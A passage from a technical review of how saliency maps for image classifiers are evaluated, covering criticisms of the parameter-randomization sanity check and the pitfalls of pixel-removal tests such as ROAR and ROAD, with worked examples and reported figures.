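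They define a negative filtering rule as one that removes terms from the backward signal in a way that increases its inner product with the layer's activations. In the eight-filter example, the gradient (−0.4, 1) has an inner product of 0.2 with the patch (2, 1). Guided Backpropagation removes the negative signals, which changes the result to (1, 1) and raises the inner product to 3. The cosine similarity with the patch, which they call alignment, rises from 0.08 to 0.95.

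Their first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues to every negative filtering rule and to any random weights that favour no direction. The second shows that if the relevance reaching a layer already resembles that layer's activations, the next step back matches the input better than it would with random relevance. The alignment therefore builds up from layer to layer even when the later layers have random weights, so randomizing those layers hardly changes the map.

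The second theorem assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. This is nearly true of a random VGG16 but less true of a trained one, whose maps also resembled the input photograph less. Zheng and colleagues then applied the filtering rules to more and more of VGG16's layers, starting from the top, and used the ordinary gradient for the rest. The maps became steadily more like the photograph in both the random and the trained network.

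They also ran experiments to show that their theory predicts more than its rivals:

- Setting most of the weights in the later layers to zero damaged the maps far more than randomizing them did. Zheng and colleagues count this against the matrix argument, which they take to imply that no change to the later layers should matter. But the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, and deleting most of the weights makes such columns much more likely.
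- Random weights drawn from a ring matched the input about as well as Gaussian weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did worse. This supports the more general theorem but doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, who proved that Gaussian weights are sufficient and not that other weights would fail.
- Maps drawn from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations differed from maps drawn from the smallest 10% in the early layers, but not in the later ones. This is evidence against the suggestion of Binder and colleagues that the maps persist because large activations dominate.

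Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information in the input the network uses, and should not be read as importance scores. To test this, they rescaled Guided Backpropagation maps and fed them back as images into a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's decision was more likely to have been correct when its evidence for that decision stayed close to the original. This suggests that the maps retain something useful about trained networks. But in their measurements, the maps that match the input most closely come from random networks, which haven't learned to use any of it, so a recognisable object in a map is not a sign that the network relied on that object.

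## Is the randomization test a fair test?

We can see without randomizing anything that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class, but much of the evidence against other methods comes from the randomization test. Critics of the test argue that a map can stay the same after randomization even if the method uses the model properly, and that a map can change for bad reasons. Most of them accept the idea behind the test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it the bare minimum that any explanation method must satisfy. The dispute is over how researchers run the test and what they conclude from the scores.

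### Black pixels and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, were the first to object. Their *A Note About* answered the short paper that preceded the main study. The short paper had reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between integrated gradients maps of MNIST digits before and after randomization. It had dropped the signs of the scores and used a black baseline.

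With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of 0, regardless of the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two of these maps for the same image agree exactly on most of its pixels.

We can work out how much this inflates the rank correlation. Suppose that a share p of the pixels scores 0 in both maps, and that the other scores are positive and unrelated. The zeros tie for the lowest ranks, and in a large image the correlation is

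ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly's simulation gave a similar result, with a correlation above 0.8 when half are zero. Two unrelated maps of a digit would therefore have a correlation of nearly 1.

They repeated the comparison on 50 digits, using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. To find out why, they multiplied the digits by random vectors and compared the products, which had an average correlation of 0.424. So the remaining similarity was about what the digit's brightness would produce by itself. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

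They also drew heatmaps that showed positive and negative scores separately. The scores for parts of an 8 changed from positive to negative as more layers became random. The sum of the scores approached zero, because completeness ties the sum to the output for the original label, which the randomized network no longer predicted. An ordinary heatmap hides this change because the software rescales every map to full brightness.

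Sundararajan and Taly say they have shown only that the earlier evidence did not establish that attribution methods are untrustworthy, not that the methods can be trusted. They tested one method on one dataset. They also concede that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, which is the best reply to their objection. Adebayo and colleagues found that the digit stays visible in a heatmap of absolute values, and the figure of 0.424 means that much of the pixel ordering would remain if random numbers replaced the gradient.

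*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplication by the input. Randomizing the last layer of an Inception network brought the rank correlation close to zero for both versions. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the maps with the multiplication still showed the structure of the input, while the maps without it looked random. Leaving out the multiplication removes the digit's shape, but the scores are then average slopes rather than contributions.

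### Does the task decide the result?

Correcting the score doesn't help if the accurate map is the same for the trained network and the random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except the digit. A random network that responds to anything in the image must respond to the digit, so an accurate map could highlight the digit for both networks. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, whose photographs tend to show a single centred object.

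They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The saliency map S depends on the network M and the image X. The task T affects both of these, because it determines what the trained network learns and also which images the testers use. This creates a second connection between the network and the map, M ← T → X → S, which statisticians call a back-door path. To measure the effect of the network alone, we have to compare the networks within each task and then average over tasks:

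Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test is the special case that uses only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew that the right map would differ from a random network's map:

- They deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half, and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
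- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the photograph from one fixed group of five classes, and a fine-tuned ResNet18 got about 77% right.

In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the Guided Backpropagation maps for trained networks differed clearly from those for random networks and highlighted the right object. In the example with photographs of an espresso and a baboon, the maps for a random network and for a pretrained network without fine-tuning covered both photographs, while the fine-tuned network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation.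 They accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that requiring a method to depend on the model is too weak a test to separate the methods in use.

These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation is more than an edge detector, but they don't answer the more serious criticism that the method ignores the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with networks in which every weight was random, and the erratum to the original study had already stated that randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. None of the new tasks repeats the comparison by Nie and colleagues, who kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized only the dense ones. The evidence is also limited to example maps that the researchers inspected by eye.

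The average over tasks can also mislead. It can differ from zero because the map changes on one artificial task, but that doesn't much help someone debugging an ordinary digit classifier, whose map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

The test's result depends on the network as well as the task, as Padmanabhan and colleagues found with object detectors. A failure on one network and one dataset is therefore weak evidence about a method in general, unless a proof like those in the previous section explains the failure.

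### Why noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues criticise both the score and the randomization itself. They begin with SSIM, which is the product of two fractions. The first compares the average values of two patches and can't exceed 1. The second has twice the patches' covariance, plus a small constant C₂, in its numerator. As long as the covariance isn't negative, this fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, and SSIM is then at most

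C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches. For scores between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.05, the limit is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009. With a covariance of 0.04, the second fraction would be 0.0809 / 0.1009, or about 0.80. A low SSIM counts as a good result in this test, so a method that produced unrelated noise for each network would do almost as well as possible.

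A method can also do better on the test when only part of its map is noise. If a map doesn't change at all when the weights become random, its SSIM is 1. Adding noise with the same variance as the map, drawn independently for each network, leaves the covariance at 0.05 but doubles each variance to 0.1, so the second fraction falls to about 0.50. The score drops by about half, although the underlying map is as insensitive to the weights as before.

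Other measures have the same weakness. Two independent noise maps have an expected rank correlation of zero. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference, after scaling each map so that its average squared score was 1. The difference between two maps is then 2 − 2E[AB], where E[AB] is the average product of their scores. For unrelated noise centred on zero, the expected difference is 2. In their experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, which they find suspicious because gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise statistically.

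However, the noise in a gradient map is fully determined by the network and the photograph. The gradient gives the correct slope at every pixel, and those slopes should change when the weights change. The gradient may therefore pass the test for a good reason. But the theorem shows that the score can't distinguish a method that responds to the weights from one that is merely noisy, so a lower score is no evidence of a better method.

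### What survives in a half-randomized network

The early layers keep their trained weights for most of the cascade, and Binder and colleagues argue that an accurate map must then keep some of its structure. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained early layers and g is the randomized later ones. If a pixel doesn't affect φ, it can't affect the output, whatever g is, so an accurate map must score that pixel 0 both before and after randomization.

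In an extreme case, φ takes three pixels a, b and c and computes only a − b. The gradient of any function of a − b is a multiple of (1, −1, 0). Unless that multiple is zero, a heatmap of the gradient's absolute values, scaled to full brightness, is the same for every g. The plain gradient would therefore fail the test, although it is exactly right for both networks.

Binder and colleagues saw a milder version of this in VGG16. They randomized everything after layer 12 and made LRP maps with five sets of random weights. A lake surface, skin and grass were marked irrelevant each time, while the outline of a fish and a golf hole's flagstick still had visible scores. A map explaining the activations at layer 12, without using the later layers, had much the same pattern.

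Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. The neuron's new weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K × √(n_strong / n_weak))

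where n is the number of inputs in each group. With groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. With nine weak inputs for each strong one, it is about 9%. The researchers put activations from three trained networks into the formula and got low probabilities there too.

The theorem covers one neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples to extend it to whole networks. As the previous section explained, Zheng and colleagues later found evidence that the theorem is not the main reason modified backpropagation maps persist. The theorem also covers only the size of a contribution, not its sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a strong region can easily change from evidence for a class to evidence against it. Binder and colleagues therefore agree with Sundararajan and Taly that the test should keep the signs.

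Networks with skip connections preserve even more. A ResNet adds the input of each block to the block's output, so information can bypass the weights inside. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their old values. The LRP map hardly changed, which was appropriate because the network was still doing much the same thing. When they split the map into two parts, the part passing through the random weights had changed a lot, but it was much smaller than the part that bypassed them. This objection applies mainly to randomizing one layer at a time. The cascade starts with the layer that computes the logits, so it immediately breaks their connection to the classes.

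These arguments justify some similarity, but they don't establish how much. They are also much weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers remain to influence the map. If a map still shows a clear bird at that point, the image comes from the photograph, the architecture or the method. The arguments also don't justify a method that produces the same map for two classes on one trained network, as the z⁺ rule does, because that comparison involves no randomization.

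### Two tests with opposite rankings

Binder and colleagues began investigating because the randomization test disagreed with a removal test. They made blurred copies of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Then they replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest, one after another, with the matching patches from the blurred copy, and measured how far the probability of the class fell. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 this way. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the removal test, but those three gradient methods did better on the randomization test.

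The researchers had a stake in the outcome. At least four of the six had helped write the 2015 paper on LRP, and five had written the 2017 paper on the removal test they adapted. Sundararajan and Taly were also defending their own method. These interests matter little for the theorems, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to look closely at the choice of removal test.

Blurring a patch of calm lake changes almost nothing, while blurring a patch full of edges destroys a lot of detail. A method that highlights edges would therefore pick damaging patches even if its output didn't depend on the network. An edge detector would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers compared only the three gradient methods, Guided Backpropagation and versions of LRP. They acknowledge that removal tests create unnatural images and that the result depends on how the tester alters the pixels.

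The two rankings may not contradict each other. In a photograph of one object, covering that object lowers the probability of the correct class, so any method that finds the object does well on a removal test, even if it can't distinguish the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. Guided Backpropagation seems to be good at finding objects and bad at separating classes, so it would do well on removal tests and badly on tests that randomize the later layers.

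The disagreement continues in newer work. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, cite the original randomization study, but their main comparison ranks methods by removal, localization and robustness. In one test, they deleted pixels in order of score and plotted the drop in the logit. They then measured the area under this curve over the first 20% of pixels deleted, where a larger area means a faster drop.

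| Map | VGG16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.30 | 1.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| Random scores | 1.59 | 1.07 |

For VGG16, the layer used for the Guided Backpropagation map was chosen by trying the options on separate images, which gave the method some advantage. On both networks, integrated gradients ranked below random scores under a related measure that alters the pixels more smoothly. Few people would conclude that integrated gradients are worse than guessing, so a removal test isn't enough on its own to reject the randomization test's results.

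Binder and colleagues suggest using randomization only as a yes-or-no check of whether changing the weights affects the map at all, and not using the similarity score to choose between two methods that pass. This seems right, although a yes-or-no check still needs a threshold for how much change counts.

### Making the maps pass

Other researchers changed the saliency methods instead. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, noticed that maps for different labels often highlight the same pixels. For a handwritten 3, the maps for "3", "5" and "7" all showed the digit. They proposed making the labels compete for each pixel.

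The method first computes gradient × input for every label. If the chosen label's score for a pixel is positive, the pixel stays in the map only if no other label gives it a higher score. If the score is negative, the pixel stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. Every other pixel becomes 0. With three labels, the map for "bird" might look like this:

| Pixel | Bird | Cat | Dog | Final score for bird |
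|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

Comparing labels in this way makes sense only if their scores are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient × input scores for a label add up exactly to its logit, so Gupta and Arora treat each score as a vote for that label. VGG-19 has biases, but Gupta and Arora found that the sum still rose roughly in line with the logit.

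In a random network, every label is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora estimate that with k labels a pixel becomes 0 with probability 1 − 1/k. But their rule keeps a pixel if the chosen label has either the highest positive score or the lowest negative one there, so it keeps about 2/k of the pixels if the scores are independent and symmetric. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels that is 0.2%, and the map is almost blank. In a trained network, the gradient for the correct label is related to the image, because that label's scores must add up to a logit that is often two to four times the others. The rule therefore keeps enough pixels to leave a recognisable map.

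Gupta and Arora's experiments supported this. On VGG-19, gradient × input showed a bird whichever layer they randomized, but the competitive version went almost blank when any layer was randomized. The competition rule also removed much of the bird from LRP maps on VGG16. In a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, it removed the shape of the 3 from the map.

An almost blank map is appropriate for a network that can't tell the classes apart, so this is a sensible way to pass the test. But with a trained network, the method can leave out pixels that matter, such as pixel 2 in the table, which raises the score for "bird" but is missing from the final map. Gupta and Arora judged their maps of trained networks by eye and found them comparable to gradient × input, which is little evidence of whether they are more accurate.

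Competition also can't fix a method whose maps differ between classes only in scale. Under the z⁺ rule, each label's map is nearly the same pattern multiplied by that label's logit. The predicted label has the largest logit, so its map would have the highest value at every pixel, and competition would leave it unchanged.

### Changing the test

Gupta and Arora ask for checks that disrupt the network less. Binder and colleagues suggest scoring only the pixels that the unrandomized layers respond to, and leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They admit that both changes are hard to define in general, and that a version adapted to each architecture would no longer be a universal test. They also suggest randomizing from the input upwards, which would disturb the strong early activations first.

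Hedström and colleagues proposed two variants of the test that work on any architecture in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in 2024. One variant, Smooth MPRT (smooth model parameter randomisation test), reduces noise by averaging the maps for many slightly altered copies of the image before making the comparison. If a method scored well only because its maps were noisy, the averaging should remove that advantage.

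This works when the noise varies with the input. It wouldn't catch the program from an earlier section that computes its static from the weights alone, because the static would be identical for every copy of the image. When the method is the plain gradient, the averaged map is a SmoothGrad map, so the result describes SmoothGrad and may not apply to the unsmoothed gradient.

Efficient MPRT measures how complex each map is and checks whether complexity rises after full randomization, instead of comparing the maps pixel by pixel. Complexity should rise because a trained network's map should be simpler than the scattered map of a network that has learned nothing. To measure complexity, the test sorts a map's scores into bins and computes their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the scores in each bin. For a map of eight pixels, the entropy is 0.81 if six are blank and two are equally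 bright, and 2 if the scores are spread evenly over four bins.

Unlike the smooth variant, this one would catch the static program, whose maps are equally complex before and after randomization. But it would probably reject the competitive maps of Gupta and Arora, which become almost blank, and therefore simpler, when the weights are random. It would also miss a highlight that moved from a bird to the sky without changing its range of scores, because entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. The 2023 paper reports that both variants made the evaluation more reliable. But they rest on different assumptions about how a map should change, so a method could pass one and fail the other.

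### How researchers use the test now

Despite these objections, recent papers still use the original version of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, published in 2025, takes the low rank correlation between its maps before and after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights.

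Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) use the test more cautiously in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They study whether a driving system relies on the same parts of the scene in a real image and in its simulated copy. They make each map by searching for a small change to the image that shifts the system's output, then recording how much each pixel had to change. For a network that predicts the steering angle, the rank correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44 partway through the cascade and ended at 0.56 with every weight random.

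They conclude that the map depends substantially on the trained weights, and attribute the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input. But a similarity of 0.56 is high for two networks that share no trained weights. Their search also favours smooth changes to the image, which may give the maps some common structure regardless of the network. In another network, the maps for the two parts that mark lanes and drivable road became almost constant after randomization, so the pixels had no meaningful order and the researchers couldn't calculate a rank correlation.

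Safaei and colleagues also retrained one copy of the steering network to follow a small patch planted in a corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, the first copy's maps put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and the second copy's maps put 0.7 times as much. This is stronger evidence than the randomization result because the researchers knew which part of the image each copy was using.

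## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction?

Removal tests delete the pixels that a saliency map highlights and rank saliency methods by how far the network's score falls. These rankings conflict with the randomization test. They can also conflict with each other, because they depend heavily on what the tester puts in place of the deleted pixels.

### Deletion and insertion curves

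*RISE* (2018) defines two versions of the test. Deletion removes the pixels gradually, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts from an uninformative image, such as a blurred copy, and restores the pixels in the same order. The result is the area under the curve, which for a good map should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

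Suppose a photograph has four patches, which show a bird's head, its wing, a leaf and some sky. The network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 if it sees the head and the wing, 0.8 if it sees only one of them, and 0.1 if it sees neither. One map ranks the patches correctly (head, wing, leaf, sky), and another puts the leaf ahead of the wing:

| Patches deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
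|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, leaf second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Insertion, leaf second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The mistake makes the second map's deletion score much worse but barely affects its insertion score, because the deletion curve stays high until all the evidence is gone and the insertion curve rises as soon as any of it appears.

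The example assumes that a patch can be absent. A real network needs a number for every pixel, so the tester has to fill the hole with grey, black or something else. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of these unfamiliar holes alone. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of holes reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of what a network needs to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs with holes.

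### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore made retraining part of the test, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a network and draw a map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, the ones with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the saliency method's result.

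They tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), removing the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They also tried the reverse, keeping those pixels and removing the rest. This made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. Few other researchers have the computing power for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 retrainings to compare eight methods, and used only the small images of CIFAR-10 for that reason.

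Two controls ignored the network altogether. One gave pixels random scores, and the other was an edge detector. These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels:

| Scores used to choose the pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| (no pixels removed) | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
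| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

SmoothGrad here averages gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random scores here. The paper reports this for every level of removal, but its figures include an exception. With 10% of the pixels removed from Birdsnap images, accuracy fell to 58.47% using Guided Backpropagation and only to 60.11% using random scores.

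Some of this failure comes from how ROAR treated negative scores. It ranked the raw scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important and stayed in the image. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, all three methods did slightly better than random. The squared version is the fairer test of a heatmap that shows absolute values, but slightly better than random is still a poor result for methods that use the network's weights.

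SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Hooker and colleagues did not know why the two methods worked so well and left the question to later research.

### Does ROAR test the network or the data?

The map explains the old network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Hooker and colleagues checked that this was sound on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative:

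x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label y determined by whether z > 0

Here a is zero except in its first four entries, η is noise shared by all 16 features in proportions set by d, and ε is a little extra noise. They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative features last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too. They concluded that ROAR had correctly identified the ranking as bad.

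The linear model does use the other twelve features. They contain the same noise as the informative four, so the model can use them to subtract it. Its best weights are roughly proportional to a − d(a·d)/‖d‖², which is generally not zero where a is zero. Deleting the twelve features brings the noise back, so the old model's accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the informative four. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the old model relied on the twelve features, while ROAR correctly showed which features the label can be predicted from.

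Duplicated features can make the two answers contradict each other. Suppose a network predicts a price as 3a + b, where a and b vary independently and by equal amounts. The data also contain c, an exact copy of a, but the network ignores c. A correct map for this network ranks a first, then b, then c.

If ROAR removes one feature, it scores the correct map below a wrong one. The correct map ranks a first, but without a, the new network uses c instead and still predicts the price perfectly. Removing b, which the wrong map ranks first, does more damage because no other feature can replace it. If ROAR removes two features, removing a and c does the most damage, so the map that highlights them scores best, even though the original network ignores c.

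Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundancy can hide the loss of a feature, so they test several levels of removal. Accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy has gone. This can reveal that copies exist, but in the price example the correct map still never ranks first. They also warn that, for models that use only a few of the available features, ROAR can rank random scores above the best possible ones unless the tester recomputes the scores after every retraining. They consider deep networks exempt because all the inputs can contribute to a prediction. But a network that can use every pixel may still depend much more on one of two copies than on the other.

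Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so they often contain much the same information. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no drop in accuracy for integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, until 70% of the pixels had been removed. These methods may have chosen unimportant pixels, or the remaining pixels may have supplied the same information, and ROAR can't distinguish between these explanations.

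### What the shape of the hole gives away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how this affects the score in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

In their example, a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then answer perfectly using the position of the hole. Because its accuracy doesn't fall, the good map gets the worst possible result.

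Rong and colleagues describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the test ought to measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third is the information the mask would add about the class if the altered image were already known.

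In the left-or-right example, the class carries 1 bit of information if both sides are equally likely. The remaining background gives no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask identifies the class completely, so the second is 1. If the holes are filled with an unmistakable grey, the mask can be read from the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hides the mask completely, the third term is 1 and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The new network then has to guess the class, so the good map gets the best possible result.

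The SmoothGrad results on Food 101 may show such a leak. A network trained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest reached 83.30% accuracy, and one trained on only the lowest-scoring 10% reached 83.14%. A random 10% gave about 68%. Both sets may have beaten the random one because the highest scores mark strong evidence for the class and the lowest mark strong evidence against it. But the new networks may also have identified the dish from the pattern of surviving pixels.

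Rong and colleagues propose an alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, if a row of pixels is 0.2, missing, missing, 0.8, and each missing pixel must equal the average of the two beside it, the filled values are 0.4 and 0.6 before noise is added. Without the noise, a large filled area would be unusually smooth, and a network could learn to recognise it.

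Hiding the holes also makes the images more like the ones the original network was trained on, so ROAD skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. With the holes filled this way, Rong and colleagues found that the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0.94 when they removed the lowest-scoring first. Skipping the retraining also means that the test again measures the network that the map is supposed to explain.

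### Why blurry maps do well

ROAD hides the shape of the hole from the network, but shape also determines how much information the hole removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with two kinds of random removal. One deleted scattered pixels and the other deleted a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used the network:

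| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The neighbours of a single missing pixel show roughly what colour it was, but the middle of a large missing rectangle has no surviving neighbours. Removing 90% of the pixels as a randomly placed rectangle left the retrained network with only 5.3% accuracy. ROAR scores a saliency map more highly the further accuracy falls, so the random rectangle would count as an excellent map.

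The case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is weakened because both methods tend to remove compact regions, while Hooker and colleagues compared them with scattered random pixels. The Birdsnap accuracies after removal, 12.40% and 9.23%, look less impressive beside the 5.3% for random rectangles, although the two experiments used different bird photographs. A fairer control would remove random regions as compact as the ones removed using the map.

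Song and colleagues also tested whether blurring a map improves its result. A procedure that uses only the map cannot add information about the network to it, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. They applied two such procedures, a Gaussian blur and a filter that replaces each score with the largest one nearby. For each, they made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. The blur improved the ROAR result in 76 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The filter improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76.

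The blurred maps were not necessarily less faithful, because averaging can remove noise and so rank the pixels better, even though it adds no new information. But Song and colleagues also measured how patchy each unblurred map's mask was, by how much neighbouring pixels differed. On each dataset and at each level of removal, a linear fit to this measure accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. So a mask's compactness predicted a method's result very well, without any information about the network. ROAD's filling probably doesn't fix this problem, because it restores isolated pixels from their neighbours much better than the middle of a large hole.

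*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* contains a similar case. On ROAR, its method performed slightly worse than Grad-CAM and another method that produces smooth maps, but it matched them after its maps were smoothed.

### Do removal tests agree with each other?

A test that gives inconsistent results can't be measuring faithfulness accurately, under any definition of faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked the consistency of removal tests that don't retrain the network. They used one network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared the gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepSHAP and an edge detector. They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring.

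The ranking of the methods reversed depending on whether the researchers deleted the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first. Both orders seem reasonable, since deleting the most important pixels should do a lot of damage and deleting the least important should do little. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient × input or DeepSHAP ranked highest, depending on whether they replaced the deleted pixels with the average colour or with random colours. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient × input ranked last.

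An edge detector won this test because it gives its lowest scores to areas of uniform colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that would help anyone recognise the object. Gradient × input was at a disadvantage because its lowest scores are negative, so the test deletes the evidence against the class first. That should raise the network's confidence, but for 59% of the images the confidence was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where it was 0.8 or lower, the methods with negative scores did better than random.

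Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The same test gave 0.13 when the removed pixels were filled with random colours. A method that scores best on average may therefore produce one of the worse maps for a particular image. ROAR can't detect this because it scores a method over a whole dataset, not on individual maps.

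Another metric deletes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting drop in the class probability. If this metric and the highest-first deletion test both measured faithfulness, they should rate the same maps highly. Across images, the correlation between their results was 0.34 for the gradient and 0.00 for DeepSHAP.

All these figures come from one small network. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not as a measure of how often they are. They suggest that researchers repeat the checks on their own network and data before trusting a ranking.

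### The choice of filling in breast scans

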